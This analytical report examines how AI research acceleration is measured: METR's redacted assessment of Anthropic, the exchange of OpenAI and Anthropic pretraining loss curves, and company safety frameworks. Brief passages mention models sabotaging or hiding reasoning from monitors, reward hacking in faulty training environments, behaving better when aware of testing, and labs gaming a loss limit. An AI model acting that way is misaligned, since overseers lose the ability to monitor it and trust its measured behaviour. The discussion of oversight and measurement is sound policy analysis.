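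The formula also explains why the index becomes less certain at the top. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 is expected to score 50%, one at 160 to score 88%, one at 170 to score 98% and one at 180 to score almost 100%. Moving from 150 to 160 adds 38 percentage points, while moving from 170 to 180 adds less than two, a gain that a few faulty questions could hide. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of how Anthropic used the index for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that most benchmarks were already below that model's level.

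The same summary lists other problems. Different reasonable choices of benchmark favor different models. Few tests and models appear in both Anthropic's internal data and the public data, so the link between the two is weak. The slope describes the work that went into a model, not what the model will contribute to the next one. Saying that progress has doubled requires assuming that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much progress as ten points lower down.

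### Estimates between 1.1 and 2.9

METR compared the pace at which Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. On the AECI, they improved 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It stressed that this estimate was uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

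The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analyzing the data. Other defensible choices gave estimates from 1.1, barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two explanations that METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with other developers misleading.

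Mowshowitz notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. The internal scores, which Anthropic could have kept private, make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. One could still argue that if only the public models were counted.

A milder version of the argument still holds. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a reader of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's chart with other trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data quite well. On METR's line, the AECI rises by about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before October 2025. If the earlier slope was also about 15 on the reader's version, the AECI would rise by about 25 points over the coming year instead of 29, which is still well above the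 old trend.

| Comparison | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 |
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| One jump at Mythos plus a steeper slope (dprkay) | 1.63 after the jump |

Progress was already fast during METR's baseline period. Epoch AI dated the 90% acceleration it found to April 2024, and nearly all of the baseline falls after that date. If Anthropic's progress had followed the industry's, its pace since October 2025 would be about 3.6 times that of the two years before April 2024. Readers who take "twice as fast" to mean twice the long-run average would underestimate the change.

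Faster progress on the index may also matter less in ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test of six models on real tasks from its own staff. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead the ECI. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, the kind benchmarks measure best.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

Lorica reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the faster pace. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speedup began.

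If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. AI would then be multiplying the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. So a laboratory can truthfully say both that its progress has doubled and that AI has not yet doubled it.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that researchers must have sped up much more than twofold. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through better methods, which achieve the same result with less compute. If each normally contributes half of the growth and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast, because 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. If methods normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

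Finding better methods takes both labor and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so improving methods *k* times as fast with no extra compute takes *k*² times as much labor. Cotra puts *k* between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's role, which means labor has to be 4 to 9 times as productive. Researchers would also use up the easy ideas more quickly, making new ones harder to find, which raises the estimate to about 10.

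That is close to the roughly twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally reported, but the match is weak support. If *k* is 2.5, the equal-weights assumption requires 6 times the labor. Giving labor one third of the weight would raise that to 16, and two thirds would lower it to 4. Staff estimates also have problems. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions and framing were coarse, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

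A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with the September figure. Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, people would have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. They might manage that by collaborating with AI, as they did on most of the remaining work, but then the share of work that AI leads would be a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

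The inspection also let METR compare a public statement with the private version. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgment because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement.

The private version gave METR more detail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

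The public wording was accurate, but someone with only the public report could not have known whether it meant a factor of 1.2 or 1.97, which would call for very different responses from a government. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

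Inspectors are probably best at checks of this kind. They can catch a company rounding figures in its own favor without having to determine how fast AI research is progressing.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR kept the right to disclose any removal and to say whether its findings depended significantly on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

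METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is much better than undisclosed redactions, but they still cannot follow the reasoning on two central questions. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are missing. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

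Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers shared its uncertainty. Publishing all the evidence might have led to more argument about the 80% figure instead of confirming it.

The company's stated reason, that the evidence could help competitors, is believable. Details of which training methods worked, or how a future model is expected to perform, could save a competitor months. It is harder to tell whether every redaction was necessary, because the company chose what to redact and benefits from secrecy. A neutral third party could rule on disputed redactions, but it would need to understand the technology well enough to judge what would help a competitor.

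Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British parliament, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for the full report. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

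Byrne (2026) replied the same day and narrowed the request to a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne argued that a case for withholding the material from publication does not rule out showing it privately to a committee with a duty of scrutiny. This argument is strong because a parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so Anthropic's stated objection applies only if the material might leak. A refusal would suggest that the company has other worries, such as setting a precedent for other legislatures. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

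### What readers can check for themselves

Outsiders can redraw the published AECI chart, as dprkay did, and see how much the result depends on where they place the trend lines. They can also run public models on public benchmarks. METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues provides evidence of this kind, and anyone with enough money and time could repeat much of it. If Anthropic's later public models fell well short of the trend, that would count against the estimate.

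They cannot check the scores of the unreleased models, which moved the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, or the attribution to AI. They have to trust METR on both, and METR had to trust that Anthropic's data was complete. The agreement between METR and Anthropic is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both used Anthropic's records and Anthropic had reasons to welcome the finding (it impresses investors and supports Amodei's case for pacing) as well as reasons to dislike it.

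Inspection eases part of the collective action problem. The public learned an overall conclusion that Anthropic had stated less plainly, and rivals did not see the evidence. But inspecting one laboratory cannot establish whether the others are speeding up too. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers comes from benchmarks, without the same internal evidence from the rest of the industry. A second inspection using the same method would add more at OpenAI or Google than at Anthropic.

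### Figures from OpenAI and Google

Other laboratories have begun to publish internal figures, but in different units. The task lengths that Naam compared with predictions from the ECI come from two 2026 releases, an OpenAI report on research acceleration and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They fall short of those predictions, and even further short of *AI 2027*, an influential forecast of runaway progress. At an 80% success rate, *AI 2027* gives task lengths 111 times OpenAI's figure and 114 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicted.

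These numbers measure something different from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled, so they don't necessarily conflict with it. A company's models could improve twice as fast and still handle only fairly short pieces of messy work. OpenAI and Google reported how long a task AI can finish, Anthropic reported the share of work that AI leads, and METR estimated the growth of a capability score. Nobody can convert one of these measures into another without knowing how long Anthropic's tasks are, or what share of OpenAI's research consists of tasks short enough for its models.

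The three companies could close much of that gap with little effort. If Anthropic timed a sample of its 378 most specific task types, it could report a task length alongside its 26% figure. OpenAI and Google could rate their own research on the same AL0 to AL5 scale, preferably using a rater that none of the three companies built.

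## The exchange of pretraining loss curves by OpenAI and Anthropic

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models, which laboratories had guarded closely. Anthropic responded twelve days later by publishing a loss curve of its own. No law or joint framework required either company to publish, so the exchange is a rare chance to see whether one laboratory's disclosure leads a rival to disclose too.

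### How to calculate loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The loss on a test text is the average of this value over all its tokens, and is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

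Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8:

loss = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3 = (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) / 3 ≈ 0.77

perplexity = e^0.77 ≈ 2.15

On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The loss rises sharply when the model gives the actual next token a very low probability. If the model had given the third token a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.8, the loss would have been 2.23 and the perplexity more than 9. The text must be held out from training, because otherwise the model could score well by memorizing it.

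### OpenAI's disclosure and its proposed limits

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most AI techniques harness the intelligence of a model that has learned to predict, or equivalently to compress, an enormous body of text. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He admits that publishing OpenAI's numbers "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this. OpenAI published the numbers despite acknowledging the same kind of proprietary concern that Anthropic had cited when it redacted METR's assessment.

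The test text comes from OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. He also thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

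He proposes that each laboratory adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone. For example, the limit might be 0.70 and the milestone a monitor that catches 99% of deliberate sabotage attempts in trials. A laboratory that reached the milestone could train down to the next limit, perhaps 0.65, where a harder milestone would apply.

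*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the debate in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes some advantages of using loss for this purpose. Loss summarizes broad ability in one number, doesn't max out as benchmarks do, and may warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning introduces further risks.

### The bend in February 2026

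METR analyzed the figures within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest, unreleased model out of the fit.

The difference greatly affects Pachocki's forecast. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best released model, has a loss of 0.761. OpenAI would need nearly three years to reach 0.70 from there at the old rate, but only about five months at the new one. The unreleased model is already at 0.732.

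Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, reports that METR has since widened its estimate of the speedup to between four and ten times, depending on how the analyst fits the trend. The size of the bend in the curve is less certain than its existence.

The bend may also be a recovery from an unusually bad period. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, which appeared around the time of the bend, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research together. With a working training recipe, it could then have used computing power that was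 already available. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

A straight line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 falls by about 0.04 a year, which is nearly twice METR's slow rate but only about a quarter of its fast one. If gw is right, this longer average is a better guide to OpenAI's underlying pace, and the steep part of the curve is unlikely to last. But if AI is speeding up pretraining research, as Pachocki expects it to, the steep part is the better guide. One company's curve can't show which explanation is right, because it would bend the same way under both.

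Another puzzle is that general capability scores show no matching break. According to Techkoll, METR found none in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in an index of its own. METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5, in a note that had less review than METR's full reports. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before they answer. This skill raises benchmark scores, but loss on a fixed text doesn't measure it.

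Suppose that better reasoning added 12 points a year to a capability index before 2026 and better prediction added 3. If reasoning then added 3 and prediction 12, the index would still rise by 15 points a year, even though loss was falling much faster. The pre-2026 split fits OpenAI's history fairly well. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

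Some of the bend could also be a measurement artifact. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern. Mowshowitz doubts it but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small. A small test set affects the trend less than any single score, because every model is tested on the same hard passages. But a few thousand unusual lines of code could still favor the newest models, especially if OpenAI has been training them on more code.

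OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and observers worry that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 10% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.81 on GPT-4's scale. The apparent standstill between the two models would then be a large improvement, and the later acceleration would look less dramatic.

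### Why 0.732 and 0.225 cannot be compared

The best unreleased models on the two companies' charts have losses of 0.732 (OpenAI) and 0.225 (Anthropic). The companies tested their models on different texts, so the lower loss does not show that Anthropic's model predicts text better. Different tokenizers would distort the comparison even if the texts were the same.

Suppose laboratories A and B test their models on the same 1,200 bytes of text (a byte stores about one English letter). Both models assign the same probability to the text as a whole, so they predict it equally well.

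| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 300 | 240 |
| Sum of the negative logarithms | 240 | 240 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

B appears far behind only because its tokenizer cuts the text into fewer, longer pieces. The false gap of 0.20 is almost as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's chart. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the gap, because the number of bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

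Per-byte losses can't be compared directly if they are measured on different texts. A model might have a loss of 0.15 per byte on code, which is repetitive, and 0.55 on prose. Its loss would be 0.19 on a test set that is 90% code and 0.35 on one that is half code. Two laboratories could publish very different figures for identical models.

Comparing percentage improvements doesn't show which company has improved more either, because nobody knows the lowest loss possible on each test set. That minimum is above zero because some of what people write is unpredictable. Between the earliest and latest models on each chart, OpenAI's loss fell by 26% and Anthropic's by 28%. If the minimum were 0.60 for OpenAI's text and 0.10 for Anthropic's, OpenAI would have removed 66% of the avoidable loss and Anthropic 41%. With minimums of 0.30 and 0.20, the figures would be 37% and 78%.

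A common test set would fix most of this. An evaluator could hold texts written after all the models' training data ended, run each laboratory's base model (the model after pretraining) on them using the company's own computers, and report the loss per byte. This is not especially difficult. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* did much the same for 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, measuring tokenizer-independent losses on recent web text, code and miscellaneous material. The type of text made little difference to the main result. This weakens the criticism that OpenAI's use of code distorts its chart, although the finding may not apply to OpenAI's particular test set.

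Even a common test set favors models that trained on similar text. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared their models on benchmarks instead of by loss on a fixed dataset. They trained small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data made training about 12 times more compute-efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. If frontier laboratories also owe most of their gains to data, some differences in loss will reflect what each company chose to train on rather than how capable its model is.

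Mowshowitz thinks the numbers don't need to be comparable across companies at first, because how loss changes across one company's models matters most. Those changes are enough to show whether a company is speeding up, and a company could promise to reduce its loss no faster than it did last year. But a common limit of 0.70 is meaningless until the companies agree on a scale.

### Anthropic's curve

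Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, notes that laboratories rarely share this kind of data, and says he is "responding in kind". 机器之心 lists values from the charts, including AECI scores.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
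|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
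| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The entries for unreleased models reveal the most. Participants in the CSET workshop had marked the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one as easy to collect, and Anthropic has now published its own, which was 6.9 points in November. The table also shows that by August Anthropic already had an unreleased model with almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out later. A rival planning its own releases would find that useful.

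METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, the rate was 0.043, but this exaggerates the speedup because the chart dates released models by when they came out and unreleased ones by when they existed. If the November model came out three months later, the rate would be 0.030. These rough comparisons between pairs of models are consistent with METR's view that the speedup is real but modest.

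METR thinks the contrast with OpenAI may arise partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This somewhat supports gw's explanation. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's sharp bend, Anthropic, which uses AI heavily, should probably show a clearer bend too.

### Kaplan's case against a limit on loss alone

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. He sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, and he supports much of his argument with examples from OpenAI's own models.

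Loss leaves out whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures from Kaplan's article:

| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) uses this pair to illustrate how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. These scores come from a rival's in-house index, but Epoch AI gives o3 a similar score, 147, on its public index. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

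Ivanov's study of downloadable models estimates how much progress could continue under a limit on loss. Among models with the same loss, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, which is 52% of the rate at which the best downloadable models improved overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap on loss would therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to frontier laboratories, especially if a cap led them to put all their effort into later stages of training, which would presumably make the slowdown smaller. Slowing progress by half may still be worthwhile, and Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements, so Kaplan's example is a stronger objection to a limit on loss alone than to the whole plan.

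Loss is an imperfect guide to benchmark results even without reinforcement learning. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of forecasting benchmark scores. One predicts loss from training compute and then scores from loss, while the other predicts scores directly from compute. The two-step method compounded the errors of each step. Regulators who set a limit on loss to prevent a dangerous ability would have to rely on the second step, predicting scores from loss.

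Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse than necessary. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers could change how they wind down pretraining, add a secondary training goal, or leave the model unfamiliar with the test's format. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a company could lower its ECI score only by selling a worse model or lying.

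Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model may be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite because it assigns the correct token a probability of zero whenever a Z comes up. A developer could also raise the loss more subtly. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test are formatting marks that a model would normally predict with near certainty, and the developer trains it to give them a probability of 1 in 20,000. The average loss would rise by about 0.10, enough to hide more than seven months of progress at the rate METR found for OpenAI in 2026.

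The reversed incentive also complicates the use of a common test set. Evaluators usually keep test questions secret so that laboratories can't raise their scores by training on them. Under a limit, laboratories would want to score badly, and one that knew what kind of text the evaluator used could leave similar text out of its training data.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories toward heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. They could train a smaller model much more intensively with reinforcement learning, or even move ordinary text prediction into that stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments. If even one rewards the wrong thing, intensive training can teach the model to misbehave or to chase high scores. Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty environments.

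As evidence that larger pretrained models are easier to align, Kaplan gave the results of an automated audit of four models that went through later training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior, and the scores fell as the models grew: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence. If size made no difference, four models would still fall in this order by chance one time in 24. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to show awareness that it was being tested, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better because of it. Kaplan acknowledges this and calls the results preliminary.

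OpenAI, by contrast, worries that a better pretrained model can do more reasoning without writing it down, which gives monitors less to read. OpenAI found that models could do more tasks without written reasoning as loss fell, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning shows. Kaplan accepts that this is happening, but argues that the AI systems that monitor other models also improve with pretraining, so limiting pretraining alone would be the greater risk. Neither company has published enough evidence to show which danger is larger.

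Lorica relays Anthropic's point that laboratories could use a pause at a limit to find better training methods. If better methods kept reducing loss by 0.156 a year, a laboratory that waited six months at 0.70 could train its next model to about 0.62 as soon as the limit lifted. The pause would give safety researchers time, but it would also make the next drop in loss much larger.

### What Kaplan would measure instead

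Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track three other things: the capabilities of finished models, on an index such as the ECI; those models' ability to evade monitoring; and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how involved people remain. He would rely on embedded evaluators to test the strongest internal models, and on a waiting period before a laboratory uses a new model for capabilities research.

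This would be harder to game than one number, but also harder to agree on. Loss has a standard formula, whereas laboratories would have to settle which benchmarks belong in the index, how to test for evasion, and what counts as acceleration. METR's own estimates of acceleration at Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz had complained four days earlier that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative. Kaplan named several but did not turn them into a single limit that a laboratory could promise to respect.

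Anthropic also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote that outsiders had tended to overestimate how much compute its models needed. Kaplan attributes the low compute use to better algorithms, and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run.

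AI safety laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 operations to help define which models they cover, so they could miss some of the most capable models. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25. The disclosure also supports the warning by Sarma and colleagues that outsiders' indirect estimates are unreliable, since training compute is among the figures analysts have worked hardest to estimate.

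Neither company published loss and compute together for each model. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis, which would show how efficiently each model learned. Such a chart would reveal much more about a company's methods, and its absence suggests that both companies still see a competitive risk in sharing this information.

### Reciprocity or convenient timing

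Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment a month earlier may be the best evidence for reciprocity. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the unredacted version contains loss figures equivalent to OpenAI's. If he is right, Anthropic published in early December roughly what it had withheld in early November, and the most obvious change in between was that OpenAI had published its figures first.

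Kaplan also revealed three unreleased Claude models, matching Pachocki's inclusion of OpenAI's unreleased model. Kaplan's argument did not require them, because OpenAI's models were enough to show that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning.

However, Anthropic was also under pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. Cotra said she hoped other companies would follow, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic by name. Once OpenAI had published, people were more likely to read Anthropic's silence as a sign of weak figures or commitment. According to the unravelling argument, this inference would lead a company to disclose even if it cared nothing about reciprocity.

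The timing suited both companies' other interests. OpenAI's chart showed its pretraining improving rapidly after a long standstill. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and tied it to the White House Accord, under which laboratories had agreed to develop safety standards. Anthropic's chart showed prospective investors an unreleased model well ahead of anything the company had on the market. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, had argued in September that an expensive race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Kaplan's article also let Anthropic argue against a rival's preferred measure before it became a standard.

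Self-interest explains why each company was willing to publish, but it doesn't easily explain why Anthropic waited until after OpenAI, since the same chart would have impressed investors in October. Most likely, Anthropic was nearly willing to publish, and OpenAI's move persuaded it by making silence more awkward and ensuring that Anthropic would not be alone. That resembles the assurance game more than the public-good game, at least for figures that reveal no methods. Pachocki's decision to go first fits the assurance game less well, unless he expected a response. He might have, since his post links to Amodei's September essay calling for the industry to slow down.

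The exchange falls short of the outcome in which every laboratory benefits from a complete and comparable set of metrics. Because the test sets differ, OpenAI can't tell from the loss curves whether it is ahead of Anthropic. Kaplan plotted released OpenAI models on the AECI, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which could account for some or all of the three-point difference.

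Only OpenAI and Anthropic have taken part, and they also matched each other's promises on embedded evaluators in September. Google is the most notable absence. Mowshowitz urged it to publish, as did users whom 机器之心 quoted after Anthropic's reply. Meta has not joined either. When a developer releases its base models, outsiders can measure those models without asking the developer, as Ivanov did.

A loss curve from Google would be more informative than another update from OpenAI or Anthropic, because it would help test gw's account of the sevenfold acceleration as a recovery specific to OpenAI. That account would look less likely if Google's loss also began falling much faster in early 2026, and more likely if it kept falling at a steady rate.

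## What company safety frameworks say about measurement

Sarma and colleagues suggested that commitments to share metrics could be modeled on companies' existing safety policies. These policies, usually called safety frameworks, tie a company's precautions to what its models can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one that includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company has to measure something close to a development metric to know whether its models have reached that threshold, so the frameworks might already contain the common baseline that the two loss curves lacked.

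### How a framework works

Under a safety framework, a company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold for it and tests its models. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds precautions, and it publishes at least some of its findings. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them as the levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions.

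OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with a High and a Critical threshold for each. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then ran more tests, and its *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that Astra had met the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. That classification required stronger safeguards. An internal safety group reviews the tests and safeguards and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide whether to release the model. OpenAI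 has promised to publish its findings with each frontier release.

Cybersecurity suits this approach because the tests have fairly clear results. A model either breaks into a system or fails to. The pace of AI research is harder to test because it depends on staff, compute and ideas as well as the model.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and to test its models at least every three months. A year later, it admitted some small lapses. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

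Version 2.0, released in October 2024, extended the interval to six months and replaced tests chosen in advance with a case-by-case argument that a model was still well short of each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks and that its most accurate tests changed often. This was a reasonable way to deal with fast-changing models, but it made the results harder to compare, because an argument doesn't produce a number that outsiders can track from year to year.

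Anthropic's promise to hold back remained in force through 2025. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic dropped this approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24 and separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

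Anthropic said it loosened its promise because of a "collective action problem", the same phrase that Sarma and colleagues used about metrics. It argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, so it was responding to pressure it expected to face. Uncertainty about measurement may also have contributed, because binding itself to a threshold is riskier for a company that can't tell when it has crossed it. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it liked.

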